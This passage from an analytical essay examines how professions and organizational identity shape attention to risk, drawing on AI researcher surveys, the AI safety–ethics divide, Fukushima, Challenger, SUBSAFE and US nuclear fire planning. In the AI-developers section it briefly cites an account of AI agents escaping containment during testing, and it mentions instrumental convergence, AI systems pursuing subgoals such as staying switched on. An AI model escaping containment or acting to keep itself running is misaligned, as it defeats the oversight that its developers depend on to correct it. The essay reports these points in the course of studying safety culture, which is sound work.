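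Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, worries that mostly place the fault with users. The identity explanation would predict such answers from people who build AI. But two-thirds of respondents also agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects in the real world. When O'Donovan and colleagues offered a list of harms, the researchers' top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime, the same as the British public's in a 2023 survey. Most of the public have no identity as AI researchers to protect, so news coverage or the facts may explain the ranking better.

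Researchers differed from the public much more in their hopes for AI. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The comparison is loose because the researchers worked in about 90 countries, while the public sample was British.

The survey also gives a rough test of whether employers matter. If they do, researchers in firms should have different worries from those in universities. The differences were mostly small:

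- 7% of those in firms named hype, against 4% in universities.
- 9% in firms named jobs, against 7%.
- Almost nobody in firms named environmental damage, against 2% in universities.

Industry researchers were more likely than university researchers to think that the public worries too much. But *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account by Karanam, the team member who did most of the coding, reports that the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in both groups. The groups were close even on a question that affects firms' costs. Some 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers said that companies should train models only on work whose creators had given explicit permission.

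Beliefs about the technology were associated with larger differences. The team asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, without defining the term, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). All the respondents do AI research, so their profession cannot explain these differences.

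A smaller survey compares specialities within the broad category of "AI researcher". For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table shows the averages.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
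| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The gaps on the first two statements are large, but the safety column probably represents just seven people, since every average in it is a whole number of sevenths. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the survey. They were unlikely to call catastrophic risk overstated.

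The last row is more surprising, because people in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. They seem to doubt that there will be a catastrophe, but not to object to precautions against one. The group probably had only about 14 people, and some may have been thinking of more ordinary safety work than the alignment researchers were.

How a survey frames risk can reflect its designers' profession. An earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, run by an organization that focuses on existential risk, asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Field reports that roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues, who work in a department of science and technology studies, object that asking for forecasts hides uncertainty and leaves out other ways of thinking about risk. The two results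 are compatible, because someone can believe that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry more about fraud, especially if the fraud is happening now.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

AI safety and AI ethics are the two communities whose differences researchers have measured most closely. Safety researchers have concentrated on whether people can control increasingly capable systems, and ethics researchers on fairness, accountability and harm that is already happening. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, ethics researchers complain that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers, in their account, object that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into engineering changes to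 a model.

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described how the AI safety community formed. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Many of the community's founding ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. Ahmed and her colleagues argued that building the community and producing its research reinforced each other. The field has grown and changed since the early 2020s, so their article is best read as history.

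People in or near AI safety have answered this kind of criticism. Field, writing as a safety fellow, attributes much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity. In his survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Navaie defends relying on indirect evidence, arguing that nobody can ethically run a test that might end in catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that treating all safety practitioners as committed longtermists is an oversimplification. They also call existing fieldwork on the safety community partial and say that comparable work on AI ethics is largely lacking. Ethics researchers may have recruitment habits and shared assumptions of their own that nobody has described as closely.

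AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers within their own communities. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 safety or ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same community.

The division between safety and ethics researchers is probably real, but 51% of the 4,564 authors in this analysis, all of whom had at least two papers, had worked on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were within their own group. These percentages are consistent with the headline figure if every tie counted has a safety author or an ethics author at each end. The calculation therefore seems either to leave out the authors who worked on both or to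 assign each of them to one side.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between safety and ethics research depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities. The figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from how researchers collaborate in general, with a few people writing papers with many others.

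Working apart would matter less if AI ethics and AI safety researchers read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers on how far each discussed the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged", which they define as deliberately refusing to engage. But a low score doesn't establish a deliberate refusal, since a paper on facial recognition can omit runaway AI because it is off topic. Most papers in any field ignore most neighbouring fields, so the 95.4% is hard to interpret without similar figures for other scientific fields.

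About 75% of ethics papers never mentioned safety, while 60% of safety papers never mentioned ethics. Ethics papers were also more than four times as likely to reject the other field's framing outright, though this was rare in both fields (1.48% against 0.34%). These figures don't fit the idea that safety researchers are the more insular group, although most of their references to ethics were superficial.

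### Does the profession shape the belief?

People may choose a profession because of dangers they already believe in. Someone who worries about runaway AI is more likely to apply for a safety fellowship, and someone whose family has suffered discrimination may be drawn to research on fairness. The differences Field found would then exist before training began. This objection applies less to Rayner's hospital, because few people become nurses or surgeons because of their views about radiation.

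Field leans towards the view that knowledge changes people's opinions about AI risk. In his survey, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

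Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, including an extract by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the alignment problem and an ordinary news article for comparison. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. However, the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 participants continued past it, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Years of training might also affect opinions more than a short text does.

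A better test would follow the same people over time. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could ask all of them about AI risks when they apply and again two years later, then compare those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The two groups' answers should diverge if training shapes beliefs, and stay similar if people mostly choose training that fits what they already believe.

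Self-selection makes it harder to explain a profession's beliefs than its methods. A person may become a security engineer because they already distrust strangers, but they still have to learn that an email can contain hidden instructions for a chatbot. So training probably influences how people look for a danger more than whether they care about it. The origin of a belief matters little when a company is hiring, since a new security engineer will look for attackers either way. It matters more when the company hopes to broaden its existing staff's concerns with a training course.

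### When specialists leave gaps

A clinician can reasonably ignore the risk of hidden instructions in emails if a security engineer is checking for them. Nobody can master five professions, and specialists usually find more risks in their own area than generalists would. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who want the two fields to cooperate more, accept that separate communities can pursue different ideas without having to compromise on them.

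Dividing AI risks among professions works only if somebody covers each danger, and some dangers are not clearly any profession's job. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked closely at the 163 papers that were not disengaged, and only six dealt with whether many AI systems, each safe alone, could be unsafe together. None of the 59 papers that did most to connect the two fields worked on making models robust against attack, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers.

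Specialists' goals can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic had biased them against marginalized groups. At the chatbot company, the ethics researcher might ask the company to delete conversations after a day to protect users' privacy, while the clinician might need months of conversations to notice that a user is getting worse. Both requests are sensible, and neither specialist has the training to decide between them.

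AI researchers don't always look to other disciplines for help. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the first report on the UCL survey, says that they want AI systems to embody human values but take no notice of what social scientists publish. A company could employ all five specialists and still overlook the lonely man who couldn't bring himself to cancel, if only the engineer's test scores can delay the launch.

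## Why some safety cultures reject warnings about themselves

Companies rarely let outsiders see how they handled a warning, but after a disaster investigators can demand the memos, test results and testimony. Their inquiries therefore provide some of the best evidence on premise 3, the claim that organizations discount warnings that contradict their identity. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, and NASA, which flew the space shuttle Challenger, both had safety staff, safety rules and a public commitment to safety, yet people at both set aside warnings about their own work. The US Navy's submarine programme instead taught its staff to distrust what they had built.

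### Failures of foresight

*Man-made Disasters* (1978), by the British sociologist Barry Turner, is the classic account of how organizations miss such warnings. Turner started from public inquiries into three British disasters. The worst happened in 1966, when a heap of coal waste slid down a mountainside onto a school and houses in Aberfan, Wales, killing 144 people, most of them children. The National Coal Board had detailed safety rules for work underground but no policy on keeping waste heaps stable. In 1963, local officials had written to the Board about the danger to the school.

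Turner called such disasters failures of foresight. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective, explains that he thought they develop in stages. An organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During an "incubation period", often lasting years, events that contradict those beliefs pile up without anyone noticing or understanding them. Then one more event sets off the disaster. Rescue follows, and people revise their beliefs.

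Some of the reasons Turner gives for missed warning signs concern beliefs. Staff concentrate on a familiar danger that hides a bigger one, or they dismiss complaints from outsiders. Other reasons, such as out-of-date rules, have little to do with identity. Tombs (1990), writing about the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, quotes Turner's point that the people able to act often don't get the relevant information in time and in a usable form. A disaster can therefore incubate in an organization without a strong identity. Turner also observed that powerful organizations define which hazards count, so officials may ignore a complaint simply because they have the power to.

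No organization can attend to everything. Turner suggested that decision-makers coordinate partly by agreeing to neglect the same considerations. Nick Pidgeon, who completed the second edition of Turner's book after Turner's death, applied this idea to safety culture. *The limits to safety* (Pidgeon, 1997) examines how culture relates to both the resilience and the vulnerability of institutions. Pidgeon argues that a safety culture directs attention toward some dangers and therefore away from others. The Coal Board's staff learned from rules about gas and roof falls to look for danger underground rather than in the heaps on the mountain.

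The same is true of any training, however good, so it doesn't establish premise 3. The Coal Board was looking for danger in the wrong place, which is different from refusing to believe something unpleasant about itself. Fukushima is a better test, because TEPCO's own staff calculated the danger three years before the accident.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled nearly all its safety equipment, and the cores of three reactors melted. NAIIC, an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament, concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that TEPCO and its regulators could and should have foreseen and prevented it. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) recounts that the commission traced the root causes to organizational and regulatory systems that supported faulty decisions,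 and criticized TEPCO's lack of safety culture.

Critics saw TEPCO's first internal report on the Fukushima accident as self-justification. Its second, *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), was much more candid about how staff had responded to successive warnings.

| Year | Warning | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers raised the tsunami height to plan for from 3.1 metres to as much as 5.7 | Raised pumps and made buildings watertight |
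| 2002 | A government research body said a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could strike anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima | Left the question to a longer study by the engineering society |
| 2004 | The Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at a nuclear plant in Madras | Began a long-term review of waterproofing for pumps |
| 2006 | A trainee worked out what higher tsunamis would do to one reactor, and which measures would help | Did not seriously evaluate the measures |
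| 2008 | A calculation based on the government body's opinion produced a tsunami of 15.7 metres | Estimated the cost of a wall, made no announcement, and in 2009 asked the engineering society to review the assumptions |

The two warnings from 2002 are close to the matched pair that premise 3 requires. Both came from groups of experts and were uncertain. The first called for modest building work, which TEPCO did. The second implied that the plant might be badly exposed, and TEPCO took six years to calculate the extent of the exposure. But the second warning would also have cost far more to act on. The first may also have been more welcome because, according to NAIIC, power companies had improperly taken part in developing the engineering society's method.

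When an organization has said that its plant is safe, a proposal to make it safer implies that it wasn't. TEPCO's designers seem to have reasoned this way. They assumed that acknowledging the need for a tsunami measure would mean the existing plant was unsafe, and that regulators and local communities would then demand excessive work. They also assumed that only perfect protection would convince anyone. So they considered a wall costing tens of billions of yen, but not cheaper measures such as waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing backup power. Those measures involve planning for water to get in, which is hard to reconcile with telling people that the plant is safe. TEPCO later concluded that such measures might have prevented the worst of the radioactive release.

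TEPCO helped create this belief through its public relations. Employees who showed visitors around had a script, and official policy was to explain that nuclear power was dangerous and needed controlling. But TEPCO chose not to volunteer specific risks, so visitors heard mainly about safety measures. After the accident, some employees said they regretted having told people that nuclear power was absolutely safe.

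Fear of lawsuits and shutdowns affected the same decisions. Opponents of the Ikata plant, which another company ran, had sued to have its permit revoked. The electricity companies' federation, which included TEPCO, opposed mandatory precautions against severe accidents, partly because new rules might affect such lawsuits. NAIIC found that TEPCO had resisted regulation because it would interfere with operations and weaken the company's position in court. When a flood cut power at the Le Blayais plant in France in 1999, TEPCO's staff worried that admitting a similar risk could bring extra costs, more work, a long shutdown or the loss of a permit.

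Identity and interest are hard to separate because claiming the plant was safe also helped keep it open. A company worried only about publicity would still have had a reason to waterproof the battery rooms quietly, since a meltdown could ruin it. TEPCO didn't, which suggests its managers doubted the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. But they may have believed it and avoided the work because hiring contractors might have attracted attention. A manager close to retirement could also have preferred to leave the expense to a successor.

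Gaps in expertise also explain part of the delay. Reactor designers usually take into account any event expected at least once in a million years, but the tsunami record for that coast covered only about 400 years. A tsunami that strikes once every thousand years on average has about a two-in-three chance of being absent from a record that short. TEPCO hadn't trained its tsunami specialists in reactor accidents, so they had little idea how much damage an error in their estimate could do. The reactor specialists paid too little attention to how uncertain the estimate was.

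TEPCO also had a formal programme to promote safety culture. In 2009, after criticism from an international association of nuclear operators, it adopted seven principles, including maintaining a questioning attitude at all times. Staff chanted the principles at morning meetings. The company evaluated its safety culture every year and reported no tendency towards decline. In 2013, TEPCO found signs of decline dating back to at least 2002, when a scandal over hidden problems at its plants became public.

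TEPCO's confession calls for some caution because the company wrote it while trying to regain public trust, and a flawed culture may be less embarrassing to admit than a decision to risk people's lives. The criminal case produced evidence that was outside TEPCO's control. In *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama (2026) uses the investigation and trials to examine how managers put off the tsunami measures, and argues that managers should not ignore engineers' technical judgement without a valid reason when lives are at stake.

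Japanese courts have disagreed over how strong the warning was. Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023) reports that one court ordered former executives in 2022 to pay more than 13 trillion yen, ruling that better precautions could have prevented the disaster. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had called the disaster unforeseeable, while accepting that experts' tsunami predictions were credible. The Supreme Court finalized the acquittal of two former vice presidents in March 2025, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025). Newsday reports that the court held that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size. That June, a high court overturned the damages award, according to JURIST.

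If the warning was weak, TEPCO did not discount it by responding weakly. But the acquittals don't settle whether the response was reasonable, because convicting someone of a crime requires far more certainty than deciding to waterproof a room.

The industry's belief in its own safety did not lead to disaster at every plant. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, further up the coast, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima, but it shut down safely. The company had built it almost 15 metres above sea level, about five metres higher than the main Fukushima reactors, after an engineer who knew about ancient tsunamis argued for the higher ground. Tohoku Electric had the same national regulators as TEPCO and similar reasons to reassure the public, but it chose the site before it had a plant to defend. The engineer's argument may have succeeded because accepting it didn't require anyone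 to admit that an existing reactor was unsafe.

### Challenger

The space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one of them by about a twentieth of an inch. NASA kept flying the shuttle even after similar damage appeared on several later flights.

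Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, spent years reconstructing these decisions for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that engineers and managers repeated the same sequence:

1. They found a sign of danger.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk had increased.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

Reviewers then treated each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. Tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material than any had lost in flight and still seal the joint, so engineers thought they had a safety margin. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating the accident, objected to calling this a margin because the rings were not designed to erode at all. In 1985, after hot gas got past one ring and damaged its backup, NASA placed a formal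 constraint on further launches but then waived it for each flight.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known anomaly because nothing has yet gone wrong. People accepted a little erosion at first and later accepted slightly more than they had already approved, so nobody had to decide in 1981 that serious erosion was acceptable.

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next day because freezing weather was forecast. The worst gas leak so far had happened on the coldest launch, and the engineers did not want to fly in even colder weather. NASA's managers challenged the reasoning, Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

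Vaughan concluded that most of the people involved sincerely thought they were acting safely. She had expected to find managers knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers break a rule after weighing the benefits against the drawbacks. Vaughan rejected this explanation because NASA's procedures allowed the waivers that looked like violations from outside. Engineers had also documented the erosion openly, and some who opposed the last launch had supported earlier decisions to fly.

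Her argument is persuasive about the years of official reviews, but less so about what everyone involved believed. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a joint failure could kill the crew. So at least one insider had not accepted the erosion as normal, and his managers knew it, though they may have believed he was wrong.

Schedule pressure alone can't explain why managers flew with a suspect seal. NASA had promised far more flights than it was achieving, and this launch had already slipped several times. Barkett and colleagues argue that the pressure reversed the burden of proof, so that people who wanted to wait had to show that the launch was unsafe. But the day before the accident, NASA had postponed the launch because of a stuck hatch fitting and high winds, so managers were willing to lose a day over problems they recognized.

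Professional identity helps to explain which problems shuttle engineers recognized. They took pride in basing decisions on measurements, and in their reviews a bad feeling about a component did not count as evidence. Boisjoly and his colleagues had few measurements when they argued, the night before the launch, against flying Challenger in the cold. Their two worst examples of leaking gas came from the coldest previous launch and from one on a warm day, so their case looked inconsistent. Demanding numbers normally made the shuttle safer by exposing weak arguments. That night it favoured the people who wanted to fly, because nobody had good numbers for such cold weather.

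Challenger is good evidence for premise 2, because the engineers' idea of their profession affected which warnings counted. It is much weaker evidence for premise 3. NASA and Thiokol staff studied the O-rings repeatedly, which people avoiding an unwelcome truth would be unlikely to do. Repeated exposure alone can also make a danger seem ordinary, even in an organization with a modest view of itself.

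### Organizations that expect to fail

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. They did some of their best-known fieldwork on US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover landed jets on a short, moving deck. Anyone on the flight deck, however junior, could stop a landing if something looked wrong.

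In an often-repeated story, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson lost a tool on deck, where an engine might suck it in, and reported his mistake. His superiors sent the aircraft already in the air to land ashore until the crew found the tool. The next day they praised him at a ceremony. By contrast, TEPCO's staff expected trouble if they admitted to a flaw.

*Unsafe at any AUC* lists several habits that researchers associate with these organizations. Their members investigate small irregularities, value maintenance, check each other's work, and study failures in order to improve the system rather than to find a culprit. The psychologist Karl Weick and his co-author Kathleen Sutcliffe call the underlying attitude a "preoccupation with failure".

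The carrier research has its own selection problem, because the researchers chose organizations with good records. Carriers have not always been safe, either. A fire on the USS Forrestal killed 134 people in 1967. Stopping a landing is also less disruptive than closing a nuclear plant, since the pilot can usually fly around and try again.

The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is more informative because the same organization changed its practices. USS Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a failed pipe joint that let water into the engine room. Before the dive, a shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's brazed joints with ultrasound and found about one in seven below standard. Thresher went to sea with many other joints untested. The Navy had neglected a warning about its own work, much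 as TEPCO later did.

The US Navy set up SUBSAFE in 1963, the year it lost the submarine Thresher. The programme covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and help it surface if water gets in. Each part needs a record, such as a test result, showing that the material and the work meet the standard. An experienced engineer's assurance isn't enough. Departures from the rules need approval from technical authorities who are separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and auditors check headquarters as well as shipyards. Staff hear about Thresher in regular training, and the programme's leaders warn them against ignorance, arrogance and complacency.

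The Navy told Congress in 2003 that it had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968. The Navy said Scorpion had never received SUBSAFE certification, but *Unsafe at any AUC* describes it as covered by the programme and blames a shortened overhaul for the loss. Experts still dispute why it sank.

The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War. One of those three submarines caught fire and another collided with a ship, so only Thresher's loss closely matches the danger the programme addresses. Better designs and materials probably helped prevent losses too. Still, the Navy has gone six decades without losing a certified submarine at sea, which is strong evidence that an organization can keep looking for its own mistakes long after a disaster.

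A disaster isn't enough to make an organization accept warnings about itself. NASA reformed its safety organization after Challenger, but in 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting that foam would break off the fuel tank and hit the spacecraft. Vaughan saw the same process in both accidents. Both NASA and the Navy had dead colleagues to remember, but the Navy also gave people who weren't responsible for the production schedule lasting authority to withhold approval.

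| | What staff took for granted | Who had to make the case | What accepting a warning would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | The plant was already safe | People who wanted a new precaution | Building work, a possible shutdown, trouble in court |
| NASA before Challenger | Some O-ring erosion was tolerable | On the last night, people who wanted to wait | A delayed launch and perhaps a long redesign |
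| Aircraft carriers | Somebody could make a mistake at any moment | Nobody, since any crew member could stop a landing | Usually minutes, sometimes hours |
| SUBSAFE | Work might be faulty until records showed otherwise | People who wanted the submarine to sail | Repairs and a later departure |

The identities in the table clearly differ, but so do the rules and costs. The Navy has no competitors to beat to market, and local residents cannot easily close its submarines. Its crews also risk their own lives, which gives them a strong reason to report faults. Someone who thinks money and rules explain everything could account for most of the contrast without mentioning identity.

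The groups also differed in what a warning implied about the organization's purpose. A bad weld is no reason to doubt that the United States should have submarines, and finding one confirms that SUBSAFE staff are good at their jobs. At TEPCO, the tsunami estimate undermined the assurance that public acceptance of the plant depended on. SUBSAFE is therefore good evidence that people can welcome warnings about their work when they see themselves as the ones who find faults. It is weak evidence of how they would treat a warning that the mission itself was dangerous, because the programme isn't designed to look for one.

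### AI developers

Barkett and colleagues apply this research to AI companies. They start from Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They argue that the same four mechanisms are now at work in AI development:

- Pressure to release products shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution.
- People take the absence of a disaster so far as evidence of safety.
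- Dividing work among teams keeps information from the people who could act on it.
- Outside overseers lose their independence.

None of these mechanisms requires a particular identity. Three Mile Island's operators, for example, handled small faults with informal workarounds until they no longer understood the state of the reactor, and they could have done so whatever identity they thought their company had. So the paper supports a rival explanation, based on incentives and structure, as much as it supports the identity explanation.

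Barkett and colleagues also offer weaker evidence about AI than about history. They cite safety researchers who left over their employers' priorities, companies that write and enforce their own safety policies, and OpenAI's account of how agents escaped containment during testing in July 2026. They call their argument preliminary and accept that the departures and the revisions to safety policies would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions.

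They propose that researchers distinguish learning from normalized deviance by collecting every version of the companies' safety policies and comparing the changes with events at the time. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety and make the rules more precise or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive.

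This test is useful because the policies are public and nobody has to wait for a disaster. But relaxing a rule can be sensible if a company learns that a danger is smaller than it feared, and new safety findings may appear in the same month as rival products. It would help if people rated each change, and the safety evidence for it, without knowing what competitors had just released.

The choice of cases limits what the historical comparison can show. *Barry Turner* quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow's objection that accident investigations examine systems that failed but not similar ones that survived. Suppose 90 of 100 organizations drift towards lower standards and three of the 90 have a disaster. All three inquiries will find drift, although 87 other organizations drifted without a disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often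 they lead to disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every industry examined, from oil to healthcare. That makes it more likely that AI companies drift too, but drift this common is a poor predictor of which companies will have a disaster.

*Unsafe at any AUC* examines what makes organizations act on warnings. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's own model showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, and the department then changed important assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. The paper also cites experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues treated the dissent as a formality. It recommends that organizations agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that staff don't have to win the argument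 again each time.

Technology companies already do this for service outages. In site reliability engineering, staff agree in advance how much disruption is tolerable, and if a service exceeds the limit, they can delay new features. Leaders can often overrule them, but have to justify the decision in a review. Like SUBSAFE, the arrangement gives cautious staff a rule to point to. It probably works partly because outages cost the company money. Companies would have less financial reason to support a rule that delayed a popular chatbot because it was making users more isolated.

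The paper also rejects questions about risk "from AI", including catastrophes caused by future systems, when those questions distract from how components and people interact in real systems. This is defensible for researchers whose methods depend on past accidents. It also illustrates Pidgeon's point, since a field that has learned so much from accidents may find it hard to see a danger that has not yet caused one.

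Unlike TEPCO, Anthropic already tells the public that its technology could be catastrophic, so it can admit that a model is dangerous without contradicting itself. But TEPCO's staff were reciting a principle about questioning everything while the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate was out for review, so Anthropic's readiness to admit danger is weak evidence of how it would treat a warning that its safety methods don't work or that its calculated bet is wrong.

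## How armed forces rank the dangers of their own technology

Armed forces can admit that their technology is dangerous more easily than TEPCO could, because they buy weapons to do damage. They still have to decide which kinds of damage to study. For about half a century, American nuclear planners calculated how far a bomb's blast would wreck buildings but left out the damage from the fires it would start. Lynn Eden, who studies nuclear history at Stanford University, sought to explain the omission in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), which developed the idea of an organizational frame.

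### Blast and fire

A nuclear explosion over a city starts many fires almost at once. They heat an enormous volume of air, which rises and draws in cooler air from the edges at hurricane force. The wind intensifies the fire (Eden, *Physics & Society*, American Physical Society, 2005). Physicists call this a mass fire, commonly known as a firestorm, and nobody inside it survives. At Hiroshima, a 15-kiloton bomb burned out 4.4 square miles within hours.

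Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon that explodes 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, quotes her estimate that the mass fire would cover about 40 to 65 square miles, a circle with a radius of roughly 3.6 to 4.5 miles. A 2005 review of the book, also titled *Whole World on Fire*, quotes 45 to 60 square miles. For weapons of about 100 kilotons or more, Eden writes, fire would usually do damage two to five times farther out than blast. Area grows with the square of distance, so even if fire reached only twice as far as blast, a planner who counted only blast would miss three-quarters of the destroyed area.

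Eden traces the omission to the years before the Second World War, when American airmen adopted a doctrine of precision bombing, which meant destroying particular factories and military installations with high explosives. British airmen, who bombed mostly at night, learned to burn whole districts. The Americans burned cities too, above all in Japan in 1945, but their intelligence analysts who studied targets kept working on how to knock down individual structures.

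That problem determined whom the Air Force hired. Its analysts worked with civil engineers such as Nathan Newmark of the University of Illinois, who knew how buildings respond to sudden force, but brought in no comparable experts on fire. By the early 1950s the analysts used a system of "vulnerability numbers" to predict blast damage to each type of target with considerable accuracy.

Nuclear tests then widened the gap. Fire can destroy evidence of blast damage, so testers took care to prevent it. According to Burr, they made a wooden-frame house highly fire-resistant before a 1953 test in Nevada, and photographs of the blast destroying it became famous. John Lewis, who planned tests for the defence department, recalls in a letter in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire* that researchers studied ignition separately to keep the effects from mixing. He writes that fire damage faded in importance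 as results from clean test structures replaced the data from Japan.

Eden argues that the process reinforced itself. Analysts could predict blast because they had spent years studying it, but they came to think that blast was predictable by nature and fire was not. *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (Hughes, 2006) quotes her definition of an organizational frame as the perspective from which an organization decides "what counts as problems, how problems are represented", which strategies to use, and what requirements a solution must meet. In *Response to My Critics* (2006), Eden adds that an organization's history and goals lead it to recruit people with certain skills, and that those skills limit what it can find out.

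She also gives an example of how a frame works in conversation. At a military briefing on the nuclear war plan, an audience member asked how many people the plan would kill. The officer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and went on with his slides.

### Warnings from inside the government

Planners were warned about fire. In 1952, analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city should be expected to cause a firestorm out to four miles. In 1960, Eisenhower's defence secretary, his science adviser George Kistiakowsky, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected that the military's first integrated nuclear war plan, drawn up that year, counted only blast. Burke pointed out that the ruins of Hiroshima would not have met the plan's standard for adequate damage. In documents that Burr reproduces, the planning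 staff answered in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur".

In the late 1970s the physicist Harold Brode began developing a method to predict fire damage, with money first from the federal emergency agency and then from the Defense Nuclear Agency. Public alarm about "nuclear winter", the idea that smoke from burning cities could cool the planet, brought him more funding after 1983. By the early 1990s his team and the military's own planners had calculated combined blast and fire damage for 50 sample targets and then for 300. They had also shown how to fit the results into the existing system of vulnerability numbers.

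In early 1991 the government came close to adopting the method. But the Cold War was ending, and Brode's supporters could not persuade senior officers that the change was feasible or necessary. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, stopped the work. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden, meaning that it only made an already devastating attack worse. Eden dates the decision to the end of 1991 in one article and to 1992 in another. As of October 2004, US war planners still left fire out when they calculated damage to intended targets.

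Colley was a naval officer, and the head of the Navy had made the opposite argument in 1960. So although the frame started in Air Force doctrine, it seems to have reflected the planning office and its methods more than how the Air Force saw itself. The office may have kept using it long after the people who had reasons for it left.

### Could planners have calculated fire?

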